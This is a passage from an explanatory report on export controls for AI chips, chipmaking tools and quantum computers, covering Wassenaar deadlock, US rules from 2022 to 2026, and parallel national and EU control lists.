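The evidence against Russia is strongest for quantum technology. Brockmann and Héau report that Russia blocked American proposals in this field, citing a public talk by Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS. Like the European officials who blamed Russia, Estevez was in a position to know but had an interest in blaming it.

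Russia accepted the control on software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors before the invasion, so the war is the most likely reason the related control on making the transistors failed. The reason is less clear for 3D printing. Russia may have objected to the printers but not to the metal powders, or the experts may have needed longer to describe the printers.

US policy may also have contributed to the limited results of 2025. SIPRI's backgrounder cites reports that the US Commerce Department restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings that March. The restrictions cannot explain the earlier failures, but a proposal is less likely to be adopted when the country most interested in it sends fewer experts.

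Russian objections matter in every row of the table only because the consensus rule lets one state block the rest. The member states would probably have adopted the quantum and chipmaking entries by 2025 if either Russia had not been a member or a large majority had been enough. Neither change would have put the chip controls of October 2022 on the common list that year, because Washington had not yet persuaded its allies.

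## How were advanced chips and chipmaking tools controlled outside the arrangement?

The United States restricted advanced chips by itself in October 2022 and then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking tools as well. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the United States could restrict them alone. Restricting tools was harder because Dutch and Japanese companies make several kinds of machine that no American company sells.

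| Date | Step | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on chips and chipmaking tools for China | United States alone |
| January 2023 | Understanding on chipmaking tools | United States, Japan and the Netherlands |
| July and September 2023 | Licensing of chipmaking tools | Japan and the Netherlands, each under its own law |
| October 2023 | New chip thresholds and wider tool controls | United States alone |
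| September 2024 and April 2025 | Licensing of more chipmaking tools | Netherlands, partly matching US rules |
| December 2024 | Controls on memory chips and on more foreign-made tools | United States, with exemptions for Japan, the Netherlands and others |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of AI chips (the AI Diffusion Rule), never enforced | United States alone |
| January 2026 | Easier licensing of some AI chips for China | United States alone |
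| July 2026 | Better access to chips for the United Arab Emirates | United States, after a bilateral deal |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote use of chips | United States alone |

None of these steps required a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking tools. Under the rule, Americans could also need a licence to help certain chip factories in China. According to a BIS press release (2022), the tool controls took effect on 7 October, the day BIS filed the rule for publication. The limits on Americans' work followed on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October.

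The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its October 2022 chip controls without first publishing a draft for comment. It defended this choice a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the controls and answered 43 public comments. BIS argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire important tools and stockpile parts. It had consulted its technical advisers before issuing the rule, but expected that the rule might have some unintended effects and planned to correct them afterwards. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule. BIS disagreed, but simplified the calculations.

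A new Wassenaar entry can take up to three years, so this was very fast. But exporters found the problems in the text after it became law, and within weeks Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, found a way to stay under one of the thresholds.

### How the rule measured a chip

The rule created a new entry in the US control list, 3A090, with two main tests. A chip needed a licence for China only if it met both. According to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a law firm's summary, the first test was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more. This counted traffic in both directions over all of the chip's connections, except those to its working memory. The second test was computing power of at least 4,800, on a measure that BIS named total processing performance (TPP) in 2023:

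TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These operations make up most of the computation in a neural network. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations.

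The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. Many chips can do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, and without this factor their score would depend on which figure the manufacturer advertised. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give the same result:

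- 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992
- 2 × 312 × 8 = 4,992

The A100 can also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, so it narrowly met both tests. BIS seems to have set the thresholds with this chip in mind.

About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same computing power as the A100, but Nvidia had reduced the speed of the connection between chips to 400 gigabytes per second, so the A800 needed no licence. The slower connection matters for training a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, but makes almost no difference for jobs that fit on one chip.

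### The thresholds of October 2023

In October 2023 BIS removed the transfer-rate test, so chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the connection. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards that area. BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that together had the same computing power.

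A chip designed for data centres falls under the revised entry if it meets the conditions in any row of this table:

| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper level (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper level (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower level (3A090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower level (3A090.b) | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

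Exporters of chips in the lower level could notify BIS in advance and ship if the agency did not object. BIS also extended the chip controls beyond China and Macau to several dozen other countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate. Licence applications for most of the added countries had a presumption of approval, so the requirement there was mainly a check against resale to China.

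Nvidia again designed products for the new limits, including the H20 and the smaller L20:

| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Licence for China under the 2022 text? | Under the 2023 text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No | No |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | No | No |

The H20's TPP is 32 points under the 2,400 limit. Because its TPP is above 1,600, its density must also stay below 3.2, so Nvidia used a very large piece of silicon and disabled much of its computing capacity. The L20's density is even closer to the limit, at 3.14.

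TPP does not measure memory speed. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes per second from memory, roughly twice as much as the A100. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, because the chip has to reread the model's parameters for each new piece of text. The H20 was therefore weak for training models but good at running them, and the 2023 thresholds gave little weight to running them.

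In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The government based the requirement on memory and connection speed, and left the thresholds in the list unchanged. A letter is quicker than a new rule, but other exporters and allied governments cannot look it up and apply the same test. By then companies had avoided the thresholds twice in two and a half years, although BIS could change them whenever it wanted. Honest exporters can use an exact published threshold to see what needs a licence, but chip designers can also use it to design chips that stay below it.

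### Why Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan

The October 2022 rule also restricted American chipmaking tools, which put companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research at a disadvantage because their foreign rivals could keep selling to China. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. ASML and Nikon of Japan are the only suppliers of the next most advanced type, immersion machines, which focus the light through a film of water. Tokyo Electron and Screen, also Japanese, are leading makers of machines that coat and clean silicon wafers.

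The Wassenaar list covered extreme ultraviolet machines but not immersion machines. Its lithography entry applies if the machine's light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if the machine can print features of 45 nanometres or less according to this formula:

smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. An immersion machine uses light of exactly 193 nanometres and has a numerical aperture of 1.35, so the formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 50 nanometres. The machine therefore falls just outside both tests. Chipmakers can still use it to produce much finer patterns by printing one layer in several passes, which the formula does not account for.

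The Dutch government could therefore use the common list to stop ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and ASML has never delivered one there. The government needed a new control for immersion machines. On 27 January 2023, officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington that all three countries would restrict advanced tools. The governments did not publish a text, so outsiders can judge what the understanding covered only from the laws that followed.

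Japan added 23 types of equipment to its national list on 23 July 2023:

| Type of equipment | Items |
|---|---|
| Depositing thin films | 11 |
| Lithography | 4 |
| Etching | 3 |
| Cleaning | 3 |
| Heat treatment | 1 |
| Inspection | 1 |

The Japanese rules do not name China. Exporters can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but need an individual licence for everywhere else.

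The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September 2023 and do not name China either. They require a licence for certain deposition machines and for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, defined as those with an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay error is how far a printed layer is out of line with the layer below. The Netherlands extended its licensing to two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, in September 2024, and to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

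The United States, Japan and the Netherlands acted on a shared aim without adopting a common control list. Japan's controls took effect about six months after the understanding and the Dutch controls about seven, and until then companies in both countries could still deliver the machines. The American rules also remained broader, because they restricted the use of both listed and unlisted tools at advanced Chinese factories, as well as the work of Americans there.

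### The foreign direct product rule

US law gave Washington a way to put pressure on companies in countries that did not follow. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad needs an American licence if:

- its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant with major equipment derived from them;
- the item matches a description in the rule;
- it is going to a destination, buyer or use that the rule covers.

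Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so the first condition is usually met. For example, the US government could regulate sales of the A100 to China even though Taiwan's TSMC manufactured the chip.

In June 2026, BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million on the German company Bosch, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a review by an American law firm. Two Bosch subsidiaries had made sensors and car software in Germany using equipment derived from American technology, and Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would receive them. A 2020 version of the rule therefore required American licences, which Bosch did not have. BIS found that Bosch's small American compliance team had lacked the expertise to deal with the new rule.

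BIS wrote new versions of the rule for advanced chips and supercomputers in October 2022. In October 2023, it used a related rule for Dutch lithography machines. A foreign product is normally outside US jurisdiction if American parts make up only a small share of its value, often up to 25%. BIS reduced this allowance to zero for immersion machines with an overlay error between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres that were going to advanced chip factories, so a single American part brought such a machine under US jurisdiction. The zero allowance did not apply if the exporting country had the machine on its own control list.

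Under that exception, the Dutch government could either control the older machines itself or leave the decision to the US government. In September 2024 it extended its own licensing requirements to the two older models, so ASML could again apply to the Dutch government for permission.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which applied the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools and introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the package added eight entries to the US list and revised eight others. Friedman and O'Casey's *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing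 Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports that BIS added 140 organisations to its Entity List of restricted buyers on the same day.

The new tool rules exempted exports from about thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. Governments with comparable controls of their own had the best claim to an exemption. BIS used the same idea in License Exception IEC, its 2024 waiver for countries with equivalent controls.

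BIS gave South Korean chipmakers a different kind of exemption. It allowed Samsung and SK Hynix to keep importing American tools to their large factories in China without individual licences. It withdrew that status from three of the facilities at the end of 2025. This kind of exemption is at one government's discretion, and the companies could not stop BIS from ending it.

It is uncertain how much the foreign direct product rule influenced the original understanding of January 2023. The Dutch and Japanese governments presented their controls as decisions about their own security. But both knew that the United States had used the rule against Huawei's suppliers in 2020 and could extend it to their tool companies, and the exemptions of 2024 suggest that they wanted to avoid this.

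### Asking foreign factories to apply the thresholds

The rule on foreign-made chips was hard to apply because a foundry, which manufactures chips designed by other companies, may not know a finished chip's TPP, and the customer may lie about it. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which gave foundries and chip packagers a procedure for dealing with this problem.

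Under this procedure, BIS presumes that any advanced logic chip belongs in the upper level of entry 3A090. The foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is on an approved list, or if a trusted packager confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A packager can check a chip's transistor count more easily than its computing power. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the January 2025 text scheduled increases in the limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Few other thresholds in the American chip rules have planned increases.

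### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend chip licensing to the whole world. The AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025 divided countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close partners | Broad exemptions from licensing |
| 2 | Most other countries | Presumption of approval, within limits on quantity |
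| 3 | China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

Each country in the second tier was generally limited to a total of 790 million TPP through 2027. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit allowed roughly 50,000 of them. Companies could obtain more by meeting security conditions. The rule also created an entry, 4E091, for the "weights" of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless their developers had published the weights.

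The tiers did not follow membership of the EU or of the export control regimes. Germany and the Netherlands were in the first tier, but Poland and Portugal were in the second, although all four belong to the EU and the Wassenaar Arrangement. American chip companies and foreign governments protested. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

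BIS did not remove the text from its regulations until November 2026, so for eighteen months companies had to consult official guidance to find out which parts of the published law applied. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a July 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register, explains that the regulations required a licence worldwide for the most advanced chips, but BIS enforced this only for certain groups of countries and for companies headquartered in China, Macau or other embargoed countries.

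### Sales to China and the Emirates

The Trump administration also loosened the restrictions on China. In July 2025 it agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip there, three months after requiring a licence for them. The next month it agreed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would receive 25%.

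The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. Exporters still need a licence. To qualify for the new review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but its newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit at about 36,000.

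The conditions printed in the Federal Register limit total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States. The exporter must also show that Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from American customers, and the buyer must screen for unauthorised remote users.

The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold and nearly seven times the H20's, which the same administration had restricted nine months earlier. The thresholds in entry 3A090 did not change in January 2026, so a company comparing only the control lists would have missed the new policy. Miller & Chevalier see a wider shift in this period towards using export controls for foreign policy as well as national security. For example, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed ones in September 2025, then suspended the extension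 for a year during trade talks with China.

In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into one of its most favoured country groups under the Federal Register rule, although the UAE is not a participating state of the Wassenaar Arrangement. UAE government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and some American companies may now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence, but other buyers there still need one. The two Emirati companies must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply for their status.

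BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's military cooperation, investments in the United States and trade controls. The two governments had agreed in May 2025 to cooperate on AI, which was also a form of coordination, but with a buyer of chips rather than another supplier.

### Remote access to chips

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing time from a data centre in another country. BIS had long held that providing computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this policy to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

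The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and greatly narrowed this exception. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

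According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate, equivalent to about 760 H100 chips or 2,400 A100 chips. Linked data centres count together if they share work as a single system. For example, a Chinese customer renting 500 H100s at one site would use about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. If it rented another 500 at a linked site, the total would be 15.8 million and the operator would need a licence.

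The requirement also applies if a data centre begins serving such customers after receiving the chips. Centres that were already serving them before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Morrison Foerster say that some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier deployments are contestable, an understandable view given the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

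The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. None of the five belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. If a government tolerates evasion, Washington may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

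The process was unusual even within the US government. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule became law.

The same rule finally deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights. The United States no longer has an export control entry that defines an AI model by the computing power used to train it. But BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so that rule still covers foreign-made chips sent to any country.

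### What "Super Intelligence" means in the November rule

In the November 2026 rule, "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" are AI chips and "SI models" are AI models. BIS explains in a footnote that it uses "SI" in place of "AI" because of an executive order. The change in wording does not add a requirement that the chips or models exceed human abilities.

President Trump signed the order in September 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes its definition of "superintelligence", which covers everything an existing US statute defines as "artificial intelligence". The statute describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This includes an ordinary spam filter, whereas AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses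 people in almost every field.

Which chips need a licence depends on entry 3A090 and related entries, which use TPP and performance density, and on the limit of 12 million TPP for remote access. The new name does not change these criteria either. BIS cites the training of "advanced SI models" with military or intelligence uses as a reason for the control, but exporters do not have to decide whether a particular model is advanced.

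The meaning of SI could still change. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), Wiley notes that the order leaves existing statutes and regulations as they are but directs the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition to Congress. Wiley also warns that American terms may diverge from those in international standards and state laws. California's governor has already ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Foreign officials who want to match the American chip controls will have to compare the technical parameters, because the names no longer correspond.

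## How did the blocked items reach national and EU lists?

Governments controlled the blocked items by writing them into their own laws. Spain started in 2023, and by October 2024 about a dozen governments had adopted at least some of the same controls. The EU added 23 lines to its common list in November 2025, which made the controls binding in all 27 member states.

### The options in 2024

By early 2024 officials were discussing "Wassenaar minus one", in which other members adopt controls that Russia blocks within the arrangement. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, the debate began in earnest that January at a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. Governments could try to expel Russia, set up a new regime, or keep the arrangement and control the blocked items outside it.

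Expelling Russia was hardly possible, because Russia could have blocked it. CSIS adds that an attempt might have alienated other members and led to a "minus several". International bodies rarely remove a member. In one of the few examples, the South American trade bloc Mercosur suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016.

A new regime could have had a different decision rule and no Russian seat. But many countries rely on the Wassenaar lists in their own laws, so replacing the arrangement would have put undisputed controls at risk to add a few dozen disputed ones. The founders would also have had to persuade India and Türkiye to join, or do without them. European governments feared that China would see the new group as a provocation, which could hurt their trade. The founders could have kept the old group and set up a second one alongside it, but they would still have had to agree on its membership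 and rules before it could control anything.

Parallel adoption avoided these negotiations. Each government could use its existing legal powers, and the arrangement could continue to maintain the rest of the list. Some affected companies also favoured this approach. VDMA, an association of more than 3,600 German and European engineering firms, asked governments to implement the proposals discussed in Wassenaar even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to have its own regime instead.

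The transatlantic talks did not settle on any of the options. Parallel adoption prevailed mostly because governments could do it without anyone else's permission, and Spain had done so before the debate began.

### The national lists

Spain issued its first national controls in May 2023. Most of the other dates below come from CSIS, which dates some measures by their announcement and others by when they took effect. Britain, for example, announced its controls in March 2024 and applied them from April.

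| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Spain | First national controls on emerging technologies |
| 2 February 2024 | France | Quantum computing and advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March 2024 | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors and 3D printing |
| 19 June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computing and advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July 2024 | Italy | National list with semiconductor and quantum controls |
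| 1 August 2024 | Spain | Stricter dual-use rules |
| 14 August 2024 | Australia | Update of its defence and strategic goods list |
| 6 September 2024 | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking and 3D printing |
| 8 September 2024 | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computing and scanning electron microscopes |
| 15 September 2024 | Finland | New export control act |
| 3 October 2024 | Norway | Controls on "critical goods and technologies" |

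Germany and Denmark also had controls in place by mid-September 2024, some of which the US government accepted as equivalent to its own. The Netherlands and Japan had separately controlled chipmaking tools since 2023.

EU member states share one control list, but Article 9 of the dual-use regulation lets each state add items on grounds such as public security. The state must notify the Commission, which publishes a compilation of the national lists. Under Article 10, other member states may then require a licence to export an item because it is on that state's list. The Commission published its latest compilation in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

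France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden have adopted national control lists for emerging technologies, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The law firm warns that the lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. Because goods move freely within the EU, a company could send an item from a country that controls it to one that does not, and export it from there. Dombrovskis, the EU trade commissioner, used this argument in May 2024 to call for uniform EU controls.

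### The quantum computer entry

The entry for quantum computers shows how closely the national texts match. It combines the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, with an error rate. In the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) the entry is 4A506, and a machine needs a licence if it meets any row of this table:

| Number of qubits | Error rate at or below |
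|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | No condition |

The error rate is the average for the controlled-NOT gate on neighbouring qubits. This gate, which quantum programs use constantly, flips one qubit depending on the state of another. An error rate of 0.01% is one failure in 10,000 operations. The control covers smaller machines only if they are more accurate, because a large machine can compensate for some errors by using several qubits to do the work of one.

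Because the thresholds are set in steps, a machine with an error rate of 0.05% needs no licence under this entry if it has 99 qubits, but it does if it has 100.

Under the entry's technical notes, exporters count physical qubits, not error-corrected "logical" qubits, each of which is built from many physical ones. They count a qubit only if the operator can control it fully, it works to specification, and the machine can perform a two-qubit operation between it and any other working qubit. The entry excludes annealing machines, which can solve only certain kinds of problem. Without this exclusion, it might have covered the annealers of the Canadian company D-Wave, which have thousands of qubits.

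The regulation does not explain why the control starts at 34 qubits. An ordinary computer needs about 275 gigabytes of memory to store their full state, at 16 bytes for each of the 2³⁴ values, and each further qubit doubles that. A large server can simulate 34 qubits, so the control begins somewhat below the point where quantum computers become impossible to simulate.

The American entry, 4A906, begins at the same 34 qubits and 0.01% error rate as the EU entry, although BIS published it 14 months before the EU text took effect. By September 2024 BIS had also accepted the quantum computer controls of ten other countries as equivalent: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain. These similarities suggest that the controls came from a shared draft.

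The numbering is further evidence of one. The EU puts a 5 after the letter in the entry's code and the United States puts a 9, but the last two digits are the same for at least a dozen entries, including these:

| Item | EU entry | US entry |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 4A506 | 4A906 |
| Cryogenic cooling systems | 3A504 | 3A904 |
| Scanning electron microscopes | 3B503 | 3B903 |
| Cryogenic equipment for probing wafers | 3B504 | 3B904 |
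| Technology for gate-all-around transistors | 3E505 | 3E905 |
| 3D printers for metal | 2B510 | 2B910 |

BIS explained that it could not use the number 5 because existing American entries for firearms and spacecraft already did.

### The US rule of 6 September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted its versions of the blocked items in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). It described the controls as the result of "extensive discussions with international partners" and acknowledged that the multilateral regime did not yet control the items. The rule created 18 new entries, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Takes New Approach for Export Controls on Quantum Computing*, and amended several existing ones, mainly for chipmaking tools.

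An exporter applies the rule in four steps:

1. The exporter checks whether the item matches one of the new or amended entries.
2. If it does, the exporter needs a licence for every destination. This includes Canada and Britain, which usually receive such goods without one.
3. The exporter looks up the item in a table on the BIS website. If the table lists the destination for that item, License Exception IEC waives the licence.
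4. If the table does not list the destination, the exporter applies for a licence. BIS presumes approval for a group that includes most Wassenaar members but not Russia. It presumes denial for countries such as China and Russia, and reviews the rest case by case.

Using the exception requires no special certificate or report. BIS adds a country to the table if that country's controls have equivalent technical parameters that "substantially align" with the American ones. BIS decides this without a vote by other governments. It judges each item separately, so a country can qualify for quantum computers but not for metal printers.

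The worldwide licence requirement gives foreign governments a reason to adopt the same controls. Until they do, their companies and laboratories have to wait for American licences, but afterwards they can trade the items freely with the other countries listed in the table. To stop exporters from getting around the requirement, BIS closed most of its other licence exceptions to these goods.

The controls on know-how were a particular problem for American quantum laboratories, where many researchers are foreign, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as a "deemed export" to that person's country. BIS therefore let most employees who already had access on 6 September 2024 keep it. It also issued a general licence that allows quantum companies to share technology with staff from countries such as China if the companies report each year. BIS asked the public what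 would happen if it later withdrew that licence.

The United States remained committed, at least formally, to seeking controls through Wassenaar. Its 2018 export control law obliges the government to propose items like these to the relevant multilateral regime. BIS normally justifies regime controls of this kind by national security alone, but because no regime had adopted the new controls, it added "regional stability" as a legal ground.

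### Working through the eligibility table

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) has 24 rows, one for each group of items. Suppose an American company wants to export a quantum computer, and separately a cooling system and a parametric amplifier that can be used with such machines. The buyers are civilian laboratories to which no other restriction applies. The table and the licensing policy give these results:

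| Destination | Quantum computer (4A906) | Cooling system (3A904) | Parametric amplifier (3A901.b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Germany | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Canada | No licence | Licence, approval likely | No licence |
| France | No licence | Licence, approval likely | Licence, approval likely |
| Japan | No licence | Licence, approval likely | Licence, approval likely |
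| Netherlands | Licence, approval likely | Licence, approval likely | Licence, approval likely |
| China | Licence, denial likely | Licence, denial likely | Licence, denial likely |

France qualifies for the part of entry 3A901 on chips that work at very low temperatures, but not for the part on amplifiers. A company that checked only whether the entry's row included "France" could ship an amplifier illegally.

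Only Britain, Italy and Finland qualify for all 24 rows. Ten countries qualify for quantum computers, but only those three qualify for metal printers. The parallel controls therefore began among overlapping groups of countries, with broad support for some items and very little for others.

The system can respond quickly. Finland's new export control act took effect on 15 September 2024, and the table lists Finland as eligible from 17 September. BIS added Denmark and more Japanese entries the same day.

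Later updates have been slower. Miller & Chevalier expected that keeping the table on a website would make it easier to add countries. But the licence exception refers to the table "last modified September 17, 2024", so a newer table has no legal effect until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changes that date in its regulations. BIS did this once, on 16 October 2024, in *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024).

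In November 2025 the table on the website was still the 17 September 2024 version. It listed six EU countries, although the EU was extending the quantum entry to all 27 that month. A Dutch laboratory in the example would still have had to wait for a licence, even though Dutch exporters were now subject to the same control.

### The EU's legal route

Before November 2025, the EU's common list followed the decisions of the multilateral regimes. On 5 September 2024, one day before the American rule, the Commission adopted an update that reflected the regimes' 2023 decisions (European Commission, *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items*, 2024). The blocked items were still left to national lists.

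The Commission had proposed changing this in a White Paper in January 2024. In May, EU ministers discussed a new act to allow the "temporary introduction of new items" to the common list, which would have required legislation. The lawyer Helder notes in *EU updates dual-use export control list* that the White Paper had also mentioned an easier route, a delegated act under Article 17(1) of the existing dual-use regulation. The Commission chose this route.

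Article 17(1) lets the Commission amend the list in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members" of the regimes. The update then went through these steps in 2025:

- On 23 May the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".
- On 5 June the Commission sent the documents to the European Parliament and the Council.
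- On 12 June it consulted the member states' export control experts.
- On 8 September it adopted the regulation, which took effect on 15 November.

The process took less than six months but came two and a half years after Spain's first national controls. The Commission had to wait until every member state supported the new entries, so the EU, like Wassenaar, relied on unanimity, though among a smaller and friendlier group.

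### Does the delegated power reach that far?

In the memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), adopted in September, the Commission argued that its power extends to certain Wassenaar commitments that the arrangement has not yet listed.

The wording of Article 17(1) partly supports the Commission's position, because it refers to commitments that states have accepted and does not require the regime to have listed the item. A government can commit itself to control quantum computers even if Russia prevents the arrangement from listing them. The purpose of the regulation also supports the Commission, since a common list works poorly if seven countries each add their own items.

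But the words "as members" pose a difficulty, because the Wassenaar members had reached no consensus on these items. The EU countries may have made promises to one another, or to like-minded governments, but it is not obvious that they did so as members of the arrangement. If a joint declaration is enough, the 27 governments could extend the Commission's power to almost any item by declaring a commitment to control it, and the condition in Article 17(1) would hardly limit the Commission.

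Cyprus is the only EU country outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it cannot have accepted the commitments as a member, although the Commission says that all the states accepted them "also as members". Cyprus does belong to other regimes, but they deal with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and have no obvious connection with quantum computers.

Outsiders also cannot check the new entries against the commitments. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* names a public document for the changes from each of three regimes, but none for the 500 series. A company that thinks the Commission went beyond what the member states accepted therefore has no published text to cite.

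Under the EU treaties, the legislature can let the Commission change only "non-essential" parts of a law, and must make the important political choices itself. Adding a technical entry that 42 governments have agreed on is fairly clearly a non-essential change. It is harder to say this of adding an entry that an international body failed to adopt because of a political dispute.

Parliament and the Council could have stopped the regulation but did not. They had another chance in 2026, when the Commission's five-year power was due to expire. The Commission argued for another five years in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). It reported seven delegated acts since September 2021, six updating the list and one removing Russia from a set of general export permits. It openly described the use of Wassenaar commitments, so the legislators knew how it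 was interpreting its power. Their acceptance makes that interpretation politically safer, but a court could still reject it.

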